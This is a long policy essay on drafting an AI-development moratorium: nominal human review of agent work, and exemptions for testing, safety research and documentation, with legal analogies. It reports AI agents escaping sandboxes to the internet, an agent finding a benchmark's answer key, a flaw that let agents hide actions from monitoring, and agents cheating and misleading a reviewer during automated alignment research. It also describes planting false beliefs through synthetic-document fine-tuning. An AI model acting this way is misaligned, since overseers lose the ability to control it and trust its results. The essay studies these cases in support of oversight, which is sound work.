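Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve level 4 work without understanding it. Approval is nominal when a person signs off on a change without really examining it. This can happen even in a well-intentioned laboratory, because agents produce work much faster than people can read it.

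About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each produced one change an hour and that a proper review took ten minutes. The laboratory would need

$$30{,}000 \times \frac{10}{60} = 5{,}000$$

reviewer-hours every hour. Since agents also work at night and at weekends, it would take about 21,000 people on 40-hour weeks to keep up. With 500 reviewers on duty, each change would get one minute. With 50, it would get six seconds, and the records would still show that a person had approved everything.

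The best evidence of what happens in practice comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). They studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally checks before it is merged. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. He and colleagues estimated the effect of AI by comparing the change in each developer's output after adopting it with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

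Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but He and colleagues attribute only part of this increase to AI. Their main estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

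The remaining human review also became thinner. The share of pull requests with a reviewer comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved silently stayed at around 50%. By the end, roughly seven in ten human-reviewed pull requests were approved without comment. Some of those approvals surely followed a careful review, since a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong also leaves no comment. But the median change had grown from 35 lines to 61, and the typical reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month.

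He and colleagues found no sign that quality suffered. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-authored changes were no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature. An opponent of review rules could fairly cite this, but the company makes customer-support software, where a bad change often shows up quickly as an error or a complaint. A flawed change to a training recipe might show up only months later, as odd behaviour in a model. He and colleagues also caution that their measures don't cover incidents or maintainability, and that they did not estimate what caused the review trends.

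Other studies suggest that the company is not unusual. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research showing that many AI-generated pull requests get no review, and that people often steer the agent instead of judging its code independently. When people do review AI code, they may work harder at it, since an analysis of 278,790 review conversations found that AI-generated code had 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that developers who had adopted AI review found it no easier to keep up. It also quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

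Frontier laboratories may be heading the same way. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Anthropic relies heavily on software to watch its agents. According to Mint, one monitor screens every action before it happens and blocks about one in 47,000. Another checks the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which around 50 reach a person. That may be a good way to find misbehaving agents, but it leaves almost all of the flagged transcripts without human review.

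### When people merely adopt a machine's decision

This problem has already come up in European data protection law, in decisions about loans and jobs. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, including for explicit consent. Under guidance that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a bank can't avoid the article by having a clerk press a button after the computer has decided. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

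The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. Counting only the lender's step would have left a gap in the law, because SCHUFA would not have owed the applicant an explanation under the article and the lender could not have given one.

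A moratorium could adopt the same idea and treat a change as autonomous if the person who approved it drew strongly on the agent's judgement. This would be hard to prove. A high approval rate is not enough, because engineers also approve most of what other engineers write. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the merge rate fell from about 91% to 85% by the time AI was writing most of the code. An inspector would learn more by checking whether reviewers ever sent work back, whether they saw anything besides the agent's own summary, and whether they could refuse a change without missing a deadline.

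Article 22 is also easier to enforce, since a rejected borrower knows about the rejection and can complain. Nobody outside a laboratory finds out when an engineer approves a new training recipe without properly reviewing it, so a moratorium would need inspectors to look for such cases. The EU's AI Act is less helpful because, although its Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its capabilities and limits, Bodkin and colleagues note that it does not specify well how much they must understand.

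### Making review real

The simplest remedy for cursory approvals is a minimum review time. If every restricted change required ten minutes of review, an inspector could find six-second approvals by searching the logs. But a reviewer can leave a change open for ten minutes without reading it, and a laboratory can combine sixty changes into one to avoid waiting for each. The minimum would have to rise with the size of the change, and even then it would catch only the most obvious cases.

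A cap on the number of changes each reviewer may approve would limit the work more directly. At 20 changes a day, the hypothetical laboratory with 30,000 agents would need 36,000 reviewers on duty to handle its 720,000 daily changes. No laboratory has that many qualified people, so in practice the cap would limit how much the agents could contribute, which some legislators might want. A laboratory could evade the cap by hiring thousands of contractors who approve whatever they see, so a cap needs a rule about what reviewers must know.

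Bodkin and colleagues propose such a rule. In their comprehension audits, independent experts pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it. The audit covers a whole contribution, such as a new training recipe, even if agents made it through hundreds of separate changes. Contributors get too little notice to learn the work from scratch. They can use AI tools to find and display material but not to produce answers. For every important aspect, at least one person must be able to explain the design, the code and the reasons for the choices. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because the whole industry understands that poorly. A team that fails must stop developing the contribution and pause any release that depends on it, including internal use, until it fixes the gap.

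This is the best of the remedies because it tests what the approval is supposed to prove. It also makes bundling pointless, since a larger change only gives staff more to explain. But an engineer might understand a method well and still miss a fault in the code. People who can pass may also become scarcer. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI ended up worse at understanding, reading and debugging code.

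Sampling keeps the cost down. If staff cannot explain a fraction $f$ of the laboratory's contributions, the chance that $n$ random audits find at least one failure is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a laboratory's failure rate is 25%, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At ninety minutes per meeting, they would take about 26 hours, plus preparation. At a failure rate of 5%, the laboratory would need 90 audits for the same chance. Random audits can therefore reveal common failures but are likely to miss rare ones. If one contribution in 10,000 were dangerous, 90 audits would have less than a 1% chance of including it. The law should require auditors to examine the most consequential decisions every time, such as the start of a large training run or a change to the agents' own monitors, and to sample the rest.

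Auditors could also test reviewers with deliberate faults. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose directing an AI to sabotage research and seeing whether the laboratory's oversight catches it. A regulator could adapt this by adding twenty faulty changes to a month's review queue and removing any that were approved before they could do harm. A reviewer who approved eighteen of them probably wasn't reading the other changes in the queue either.

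### The cost to harmless work

Developers will object, with some justification, that review rules slow down work that never posed any danger. Human review is already the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and with AI doing much of nearly every job, a rule that covered every change would delay repairs to billing pages as much as new training methods. If only 1% of the hypothetical laboratory's changes affected what a successor system learns or how efficiently it trains, ten-minute reviews of those changes would need 50 reviewers on duty instead of 5,000. With 150 reviewers, the laboratory could spend half an hour on each change. The findings of He and colleagues also support leaving ordinary software out of the rule, since lighter review there did no visible harm.

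A rule that an independent colleague must review each change would stop a one-person company from using agents at all, so small developers need an exception. The law could let the person who directed an agent also review its work, provided that person could explain the work in an audit. A large laboratory should have to use a different reviewer, because the person who set the goal usually wants the result to be good.

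Careful review does not make a system safe to build. A team could understand every change and still produce a successor that nobody can control. A law that exempts any properly reviewed work would limit development only to the pace at which people can understand it. That would largely address Whitesides' worry about oversight, but it would not give Sanders and Casar the pause they want, because a laboratory could keep advancing for as long as its reviewers kept up. A drafter who wants a pause should require human review of the work that the law still allows, but should not let review exempt restricted work.

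## Exempting testing and safety research

Even a strict pause on AI-assisted development should let people find and repair faults in existing systems. Regulators and developers will use AI for much of this work, because a frontier model can fail in more ways than human testers could check. But an AI system that writes, runs and grades a test also produces most of what a developer needs to train a better model.

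### The cost of pausing tests as well

OpenAI briefly tried a pause with no clear exemption for testing. On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training run found a gap in the controls that kept it off the internet and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Inference means running a trained model. On its face, the pause covered an agent that checks a model for dangerous skills as well as one that helps build a successor. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

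OpenAI's slowdown earlier that summer is the best guide to the cost. After the Hugging Face attack, the company paused frontier inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each workload before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. The company moved safety and alignment work into its more secure environments first. A statute could likewise let this work resume first after an emergency stop.

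A pause on testing can also block the work needed to end the pause. OpenAI had said it would resume only after confirming the repair and doing more red teaming. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. Some agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. If those agents ran on OpenAI's most capable models, a statute with the same wording and no exemption would have forbidden the exercise. Weaker agents might have missed the flaws. A company can exempt its red team from its own pause, but under a statutory pause it would need an exemption in the law.

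Outside testers would lose access too. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Stopping all work, including this kind of testing, is reasonable for 11 days while engineers find out which control failed. But during a moratorium of a year or more, known faults would go unrepaired in models that millions of people were still using.

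### How a test becomes training

Suppose a developer worries that its model invents legal citations. An agent writes 2,000 legal questions, and the model answers each one eight times, giving 16,000 answers. A second model looks up every cited case and fails any answer that cites a nonexistent one. If 4,800 answers pass, the developer has learned that 30% of the model's answers contain no invented cases. So far, this is a test, and any sensible law should allow it.

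But the developer also has 4,800 good answers, each with its question. If the developer fine-tunes the model on these, the model will invent fewer cases. Engineers call this rejection sampling, because they keep only the outputs that the grader accepts. The developer could instead use all 16,000 grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. In both cases, the agent that writes the questions and the model that grades the answers do the same work as in the test, and an engineer only has to start a training job. With programming problems in place of legal questions, the same software would make the model better at programming.

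A laboratory can also use test scores to improve a successor without training any model on the answers. Suppose it makes 150 versions of a training recipe, and the quality of the resulting models varies randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the laboratory tests all 150 accurately and keeps the best, that model will be about 5 points better than the average version. An inspector could not detect this selection by searching the training data for test questions.

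An exemption that lists "writing test questions", "grading outputs" and "evaluation" would also cover most of the work of reinforcement learning, so the law has to base the exemption on how the developer uses the grades.

### Ten alignment failures

Safety research is even harder to separate from development, because it often produces a retrained model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 carry out such research from start to finish. The agents' task was to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models.

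For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, and five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent the result to a separate evaluator. The agents could read each other's results and build on each other's code. They could not copy answers from a stronger model and never saw the test questions.

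Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the distance to perfect behaviour it covered:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{original score}}$$

A model that rose from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks. This mean falls to zero if the model's score on even one benchmark does not improve. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

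The agents succeeded on all ten failures. In each case, their top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents did not know about, and the methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, and human researchers closed 20%. The human figure comes from 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on each of the seven failures for which the researchers had submitted one. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy attempts.

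The study was not designed to test whether the repairs made models more capable. The evaluator checked only for losses, so a method that greatly improved a model's mathematics would have passed. The last column of the table gives a rough judgement, based on the behaviours being repaired, of whether each repair would make a model more useful for AI research. This judgement is not a finding of the study.

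| Failure | Behaviour that the agents tried to reduce | Likely gain in research ability |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source does not support | Large: more accurate reading of papers |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | Large: code that solves the problem as well as passing the tests |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Large: checks weak results before building on them |
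| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Some: a better critic of research ideas |
| Deception | Stating a known falsehood under pressure | Some: more reliable reports of experiments |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | Some: can work unattended with outside material |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert action for needless advantage | Little |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | Little |
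| Privacy violation | Revealing or acting on personal information | Little |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape an answer | Little |

Most of the training techniques are general-purpose. About 74% of the methods trained the model on its own outputs. Of the methods aimed at power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. Developers also use both techniques to teach mathematics and programming. In the work on jailbreaks, agents used one technique that does seem specific to safety, editing the part of the model's internal activity that corresponds to refusing a request.

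Exempting the whole search process would be riskier than exempting any one method. If someone replaced the deception benchmarks with programming tests, the same agents would search for ways to improve a model's programming, using the same evaluator and leaderboard. Such software is easy to get, because Chen and colleagues published theirs, and so did Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026). Their paper, *A3*, describes an earlier agent that repairs safety failures by fine-tuning with little human help.

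Some research improves both safety and capability. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes scalable oversight as a way to align models smarter than people. Claude agents worked on scalable oversight by looking for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. A method that lets a weak supervisor train a strong model safely would also help a laboratory teach a model skills that its staff cannot grade well. No definition of safety research could include the first use and exclude the second, so the law would have to regulate how laboratories use the method.

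Chen and colleagues also had one frontier model help to train a slightly stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 about 60 hours to improve the behaviour of an early version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried to raise the model's score on Petri, an open-source tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. In the experiments on small models, Petri had served only as the final test and had played no part in selecting methods. This experiment used the same tool for development.

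Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, and the best used only about 2,400 training examples. The resulting model scored 65% on alignment, close to the 72% scored by the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Chen and colleagues caution that they measured only ten failures and did not check whether the gains would last through further reinforcement learning. A broad safety exemption would cover this whole experiment, even though an older model was post-training its successor.

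It is also unclear how much such work would improve safety. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a chain in which each agent helps to align the next. They argue that the research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving a developer wrongly confident that a system is safe. Chen and colleagues reply that automation is less dangerous where fixed benchmarks, chosen in advance, decide whether a repair worked. This is a good argument for exempting automated repair only when a suitable test exists before the work begins. New and rare failures often have no such test, and some may be the most dangerous. Where a test is missing, the law could allow agents to help build one but leave the retraining to people until the test is ready.

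### Exemptions for whaling, drugs and viruses

Other laws have had to allow research that involves the activity they restrict. The international whaling convention of 1946 lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". That exemption remained when members later agreed to stop commercial whaling. Japan used it for a series of programmes in the Antarctic and sold the meat. The second, JARPA II, aimed to kill 50 fin whales, 50 humpback whales and about 850 minke whales a year.

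Australia sued Japan over its whaling programme in 2010, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled against Japan in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). The court accepted that the programme involved activities that could broadly count as scientific research. It asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives, and avoided defining science in general, according to the ICJ's press release. Japan had often caught far fewer whales than it said it needed, yet maintained that the research could still meet its goals. It had killed about 3,600 minke whales but could cite only two peer-reviewed papers based on them. The court also criticised Japan for letting funding influence its sample sizes, according to Eco-Business' *Whaling in the Antarctic*.

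Judge Yusuf was one of four judges who dissented from the majority of twelve. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* calls it paradoxical to find that an activity is scientific research but is not for the purposes of scientific research. The finding is less paradoxical than it looks, because a real research programme can kill more whales than its research needs. Similarly, a laboratory can run a genuine test but collect fifty times as many graded answers as the test requires.

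The ICJ's approach would suit a moratorium because the regulator would not have to decide what counts as safety research. But the case took nearly four years. Japan continued its whaling programme for most of that time, and soon after the case ended it started a new one with an annual target of 333 minke whales. An AI laboratory could train several generations of models in four years, so a regulator would need the power to suspend a doubtful programme while it investigates.

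The drug-testing exemption in US patent law shows how broadly a court can interpret a few words. A company that wants to sell a cheap copy of a drug must first test it, and testing normally infringes the patent. Without an exemption, the company could not start testing until the patent expired, which would give the patent holder extra years of monopoly (Dorsey & Whitney, 2005). Congress therefore allowed the use of patented inventions "solely for uses reasonably related to the development and submission of information" to drug regulators.

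In *Merck KGaA v. Integra Lifesciences I, Ltd* (2005), the US Supreme Court applied this exemption to a company that was looking for a new drug, not copying an old one. The court held that the exemption can protect early laboratory experiments even if their results never reach the regulator, so the word "solely" did little to narrow the exemption. According to Hunton, the company needs a reasonable basis to believe that the compound could be the subject of an application and that the experiments will produce relevant information.

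A moratorium with a similarly worded exemption, for work "reasonably related to safety testing", would leave a wide gap. A laboratory could train a new model and argue that it reasonably expected the results to help with a future safety report. The Supreme Court also left open whether the patent exemption covers "research tools", the patented instruments and methods that scientists use to study other things, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Merck KGaA v. Integra Lifesciences* (2005). A moratorium would raise a similar question, because a laboratory might claim that it needs a stronger model to test its current one. The law should state that its exemption does not cover building that stronger model.

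A closer parallel is the US government's pause on funding for some gain-of-function research, which changes a virus to learn what might make it more dangerous. From October 2014, the government withheld new federal money from projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. The pause did not cover tests of naturally occurring viruses, unless the tests could reasonably be expected to have that effect. The head of a funding agency could also exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

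The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, stopped 21 projects and later let 10 of them resume, five on influenza and five on MERS. Nearly half the projects resumed, which suggests that the original definition was too wide or that officials gave in too easily, but the count alone isn't enough to tell which. Case-by-case review replaced the pause in December 2017.

The condition on testing natural viruses is the best-worded part of the three exemptions, because it allows testing in general but excludes tests that would create the hazard. A moratorium could likewise exempt tests of existing models unless the developer could reasonably expect the work to make a model more capable. Assessing that expectation as of the start of the work would also protect engineers from being judged in hindsight. The virus pause applied only to federal funding, but AI laboratories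 pay for their own research, so a moratorium would have to bind them directly.

### Keeping the exemption narrow

The most direct safeguard is to limit what a laboratory can do with the outputs of an exempt test. It could use the questions, answers and grades to measure any model, but could train on them only to fix the fault it had found in the system it tested. In the earlier example, the developer could use the 4,800 correct answers to train its released model to stop inventing cases, but could not add them to the next model's training data.

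Such a rule would not stop a laboratory from using scores to choose among training recipes. Chen and colleagues' agents never saw a test question, yet they raised their scores on every failure because the evaluator returned the result of each attempt. The law should therefore also limit how many scores the people and agents building a successor can see. In the example of 150 recipes, a laboratory that could score only five would gain a little over 2 points by choosing the best, instead of about 5 points. Testers could still run any number of tests, as long as they kept the other results from the development team and reported dangerous findings to the regulator.

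Separate teams and storage would help to enforce this, with one group writing and running the tests and another building the models. Chen and colleagues enforced a similar separation by technical means, using a separate evaluator and an operating system that blocked the agents' access to the hidden data. No such separation was in place in the September incident at OpenAI. After its searches failed, the agent guessed that its task came from a public benchmark called BrowseComp, found the questions and the scoring program in its offline copy of the web, and searched them for the answer.

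Separating testers from developers is less reliable when AI agents are good at getting around the barriers. In OpenAI's red-teaming exercise, agents found ways to communicate across boundaries meant to isolate them. Separation can also slow repairs, since the person who discovers a fault often understands it best. The law could let testers work with developers on a specific repair if both groups record what they share. A company with five employees cannot maintain two teams, so it could use an outside tester or a government service.

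Inspectors could also compare the volume of a test with its purpose, as the ICJ did with whales. If a fault occurs in a share $p$ of answers, the number of independent answers needed to measure that share to within a margin $e$, with 95% confidence, is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

A developer needs about 8,100 answers to measure a 30% rate to within one percentage point. A developer that collected a million for this purpose would have to explain why. A rare fault justifies a larger test, because a developer needs about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000.

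However, volume is useful only for spotting suspicious programmes. Sonnet 5 needed 2,400 training examples to bring the early version of Opus 4.8 close to the released model's alignment score, less than a third of the number needed to measure the 30% rate. A limit high enough to permit honest testing would therefore still allow some very effective training.

If a laboratory had to register its research in advance, an inspector could compare the work with its stated purpose. Before starting, the laboratory would record the fault, the system it wants to test or repair, the tests it will use, the expected volume and what it will do with the outputs. Chen and colleagues set a similar rule for their agents, each of which had to describe its method and data in its paper before it saw any results. The system then locked the text. A second AI model compared the paper with the code and rejected the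 method if they differed in any important way.

A monitor that scanned all 1,601 attempts after the runs found cheating in 39, including eight in which an agent had tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. In most of the others, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. But they warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so a regulator should not rely on an AI reviewer alone to check registrations.

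A regulator also could not read 1,601 registrations from every study, so it makes more sense to register each search once, with a limit on what the agents may try, and let inspectors sample the individual methods later. Developers should be able to make urgent repairs at once, such as when a released model has started helping people attack hospitals, and register the work within, say, three days. The regulator should keep registrations confidential, because a list of unrepaired faults would help attackers.

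For repairs, the law should add a check for both losses and gains in capability. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly lowered a capability score, and a regulator could also hold back any repair that clearly raised one. The check would need to cover programming and experimental design, which their three capability benchmarks did not. Some gains are unavoidable, since a model that invents fewer facts will usually be better at research. The developer should be allowed to keep such gains in the repaired system but should need permission before using it to help build a successor.

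The limit on later use is the most important of these safeguards because it applies when testing turns into development. Registration makes the limit enforceable, and separation makes it harder to break unnoticed. Laboratories should not have to register ordinary tests or get permission for them if they use the tests only to measure a model. Requiring either would give developers a reason to test less.

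The exemption for repair also needs to define "existing system." If the definition included any model a laboratory has, an early version of a successor would qualify as soon as its first training run ended, and agents could do all of its post-training and call it repair. The exemption should cover only systems that the developer released before the moratorium began, which would exclude Sonnet 5's work on the early version of Opus 4.8.

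This cutoff creates a problem if the law bans only AI-assisted development, because the new models that people could still build themselves would need alignment training too. A strict ban would deny their developers a method that may soon be better than the human one. The regulator could license such work case by case, on the terms that Chen and colleagues set for Sonnet 5, which could create training data but could not invent new training methods. For now, refusing a license would probably do little harm, because Anthropic's full alignment training still produced the higher score.

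## Exempting documentation

A laboratory that runs tens of thousands of agents would need AI to write most of its registrations, test reports and repair logs. The draft in the Forbes column reportedly treats documentation separately from restricted work, which seems reasonable because recording what happened in a training run doesn't change the model.

Auditors also need records. A House discussion draft from June 2026 would require large frontier laboratories to hire independent auditors every six months and give them full access to company records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The Sanders–Casar bill would give regulators full access to companies' systems, staff and facilities, as Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports. Khanna's planned bill would create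 criminal penalties for developers who disable logging, according to Common Dreams. ARI (2025), an AI policy nonprofit, lists New York's RAISE Act among measures with design, documentation or performance requirements for frontier AI. Without an exemption, a laboratory whose agents keep their own logs might violate the moratorium, and turning the logs off to comply might violate another law.

An agent built on a language model takes in text and acts on it. Its instructions, its memory of earlier work and much of its training data are documents, so an exemption for writing documents could also exempt a good deal of model development.

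### Documents that do development work

A design document can settle a model's architecture before anyone writes code. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that was the sole researcher on an unusual image-recognition network. The agent ran roughly a hundred experiments over ten weeks, using about 2,400 chip-hours. Accuracy on the easiest of three image collections rose from 69.67% to 96.59%. The agent also produced a complete specification of the network, including layer widths, the number of blocks and the training recipe. A person or another agent could use that document to rebuild the network without repeating the experiments.

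*EvoScientist* (2026) describes a system in which an engineer agent starts from a written proposal, looks up methods that worked in earlier experiments, writes the code, and then tunes and tests it in four stages. If a moratorium restricted the engineer agent but exempted any agent that wrote such proposals, a laboratory could let AI make every design decision on paper and pay people to type in the code.

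A summary of failed experiments can guide the choice of the next one. In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026), a curator agent wrote a short record of each failed attempt, covering what was tried, how it failed and what to do instead. The next agent had to adopt or reject each record, and give a reason, before proposing an experiment.

Wang first tested this on scientific programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 31.6% of them, and a fresh agent with no record of the failures did no better. With one record per failed task, the pass rate rose to 36.8%. After three failed rounds, agents given a single record distilled from all three reached 47.4%, compared with 44.7% for agents given the raw code and output. These percentages would fit a set of only 38 tasks. If so, the first gain was two tasks and the advantage over raw output was one task.

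The records made more difference in a second test, on three open questions about a system of wave equations. Agents without records answered none, agents with records of past successes answered one, and agents with records of past failures answered all three. The same records helped agents solve two of four problems on a different system, where agents without them solved none. The samples are tiny and the tasks are very different from training a frontier model, but the results suggest a law should not treat records of failures as less sensitive than records of successes.

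Agents don't always follow such notes. Safdar and Saadeldin required their agent to read its research log at the start of each session. Late in the project, the agent repeatedly wrote in the log that a fundamentally different design was needed, then proposed another small variation on the old one. Safdar and Saadeldin did not run the agent without its log, so their study doesn't measure how much the log helped.

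Instruction files change how an agent works without changing its weights. Programmers often keep a file called AGENTS.md beside their code to tell coding agents about the software's architecture, the commands for building it and the rules they must follow. More than 60,000 code repositories use the format, according to *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026).

The evidence that these files make agents more successful is weak. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that four coding agents generally followed the instructions, tested more and explored more of the code. Their costs rose, but the share of tasks they completed showed no statistically significant change. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no gain in correctness in three Python repositories, though one way of supplying the files reduced unnecessary test runs. Instruction files still changed what the agents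 did, so a regulator who looked only at success rates might wrongly conclude that the files don't matter.

Other instructions can have larger effects. Partway through their project, Safdar and Saadeldin gave their agent access to research papers and amended its written brief to permit changes to the network's code. The share of experiments that changed code, rather than settings, rose from 5% to 76%. Because they made both changes together, the increase can't be attributed to the brief alone. Later they added five example directions to the brief, and the agent tried versions of all five. If a second agent had written that brief, a broad exemption for documentation would have covered that work.

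*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises engineers to maintain instruction files like configuration, the settings that control a program. A moratorium should also treat these files as configuration, because if every document were exempt, the tools would be the only part of an agent's scaffold still restricted.

Developers can also train a model through synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other texts that take a claim for granted, and the developer trains another model on them as if they were ordinary web pages. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes using 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens (fragments of text) each, or some 20 million tokens, to teach a model false facts on subjects such as baking cakes. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*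 (2026) used 10,000 documents for each fact. Beliefs learned this way resisted argument better than beliefs from statements in a prompt.

The same method can teach a model how to behave. Some developers write a constitution, a statement of the principles that a model should follow, and generate training documents about it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites research in which such training improved agents' behavior in tests they had not trained on, with effects that could persist through later reinforcement learning, but it describes the evidence on how well these effects last as mixed. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 AI-written documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. They hoped this would keep the model from misbehaving in other ways after it learned to cheat on its tasks, but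 it did not.

These studies taught models facts and principles but did not test whether documents can teach research skill. They very likely can, since developers already train models on worked solutions to mathematics problems. A million agent-written reports on training runs, each with a plan, a result and an explanation, would probably be useful training data for a model meant to plan training runs.

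### How export law treats documents

US export controls do nearly the opposite of exempting documentation. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts exports of sensitive goods, software and "technology", which its *Part 772* defines as "information necessary for" the development, production, use, repair or certain other handling of an item. The information can take any form, including plans, formulae, engineering specifications, manuals and documentation. Whether a document needs a license depends on the item it concerns.

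The reason is that if a government stopped a company from shipping a machine but let it send the drawings, the buyer would only be delayed until somebody built the machine from them. A rival laboratory could use the specification that Safdar and Saadeldin's agent wrote in much the same way. Under another part of the definition, modifying an existing design creates a new item, and technology for the modified design counts as technology for developing or producing that item. By analogy, a two-page memo on how to change a model's layers would be part of developing its successor.

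A moratorium that exempted all documentation would treat as harmless the kind of document that export law treats as a way of passing on the ability to build something. The two laws would not strictly conflict, because export law controls who receives a document but does not stop an engineer from writing it. A moratorium could likewise let AI agents write documentation freely but restrict which AI systems receive it.

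According to Berkeley Lab, the separate export rules for arms also exclude basic marketing information, general descriptions of a system, and general scientific principles that schools and universities commonly teach. A moratorium could safely exempt similar material, such as a statement that a model trained on programming tasks. It should not copy the arms rules' exclusion for information in the public domain, because a laboratory could then exempt an agent's report by publishing it and have its other agents read it the same day.

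BIS also distinguishes "build-to-print" technology, which lets a capable manufacturer make a part from drawings without learning the design method or the engineering analysis behind it. The nearest equivalent in AI is a settings file that can be used to rerun an old training job but doesn't include the reasons for the settings. But an agent with this file can change one line, run the job again and see whether the score improves. A moratorium could exempt the file when it is used to repeat old work, but not when it is used to plan new work.

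### Three narrower exemptions

A drafter could limit the exemption to records of work already done, to documents required by law, or to documents that no AI system may later read or be trained on. Suppose an agent trains three small models that differ only in learning rate, the size of the adjustments that training makes to the weights. The models score 61% at a rate of 1 unit, 66% at 2 units and 64% at 4 units. The agent writes a report with the settings, the scores, an explanation and a recommendation to try 3 units. The next agent reads the report before planning its own run.

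An exemption for records of work already done would cover the settings and scores but not the recommendation. Deleting the recommendation would achieve little, because any competent agent could see from the three scores that 3 units was worth trying. *LabBook* (2026) describes a discovery system that keeps its full experimental log separate from a summary of what has worked and which directions look promising. A statute could exempt the log and restrict the summary, but an agent with access to the log could write its own summary in minutes.

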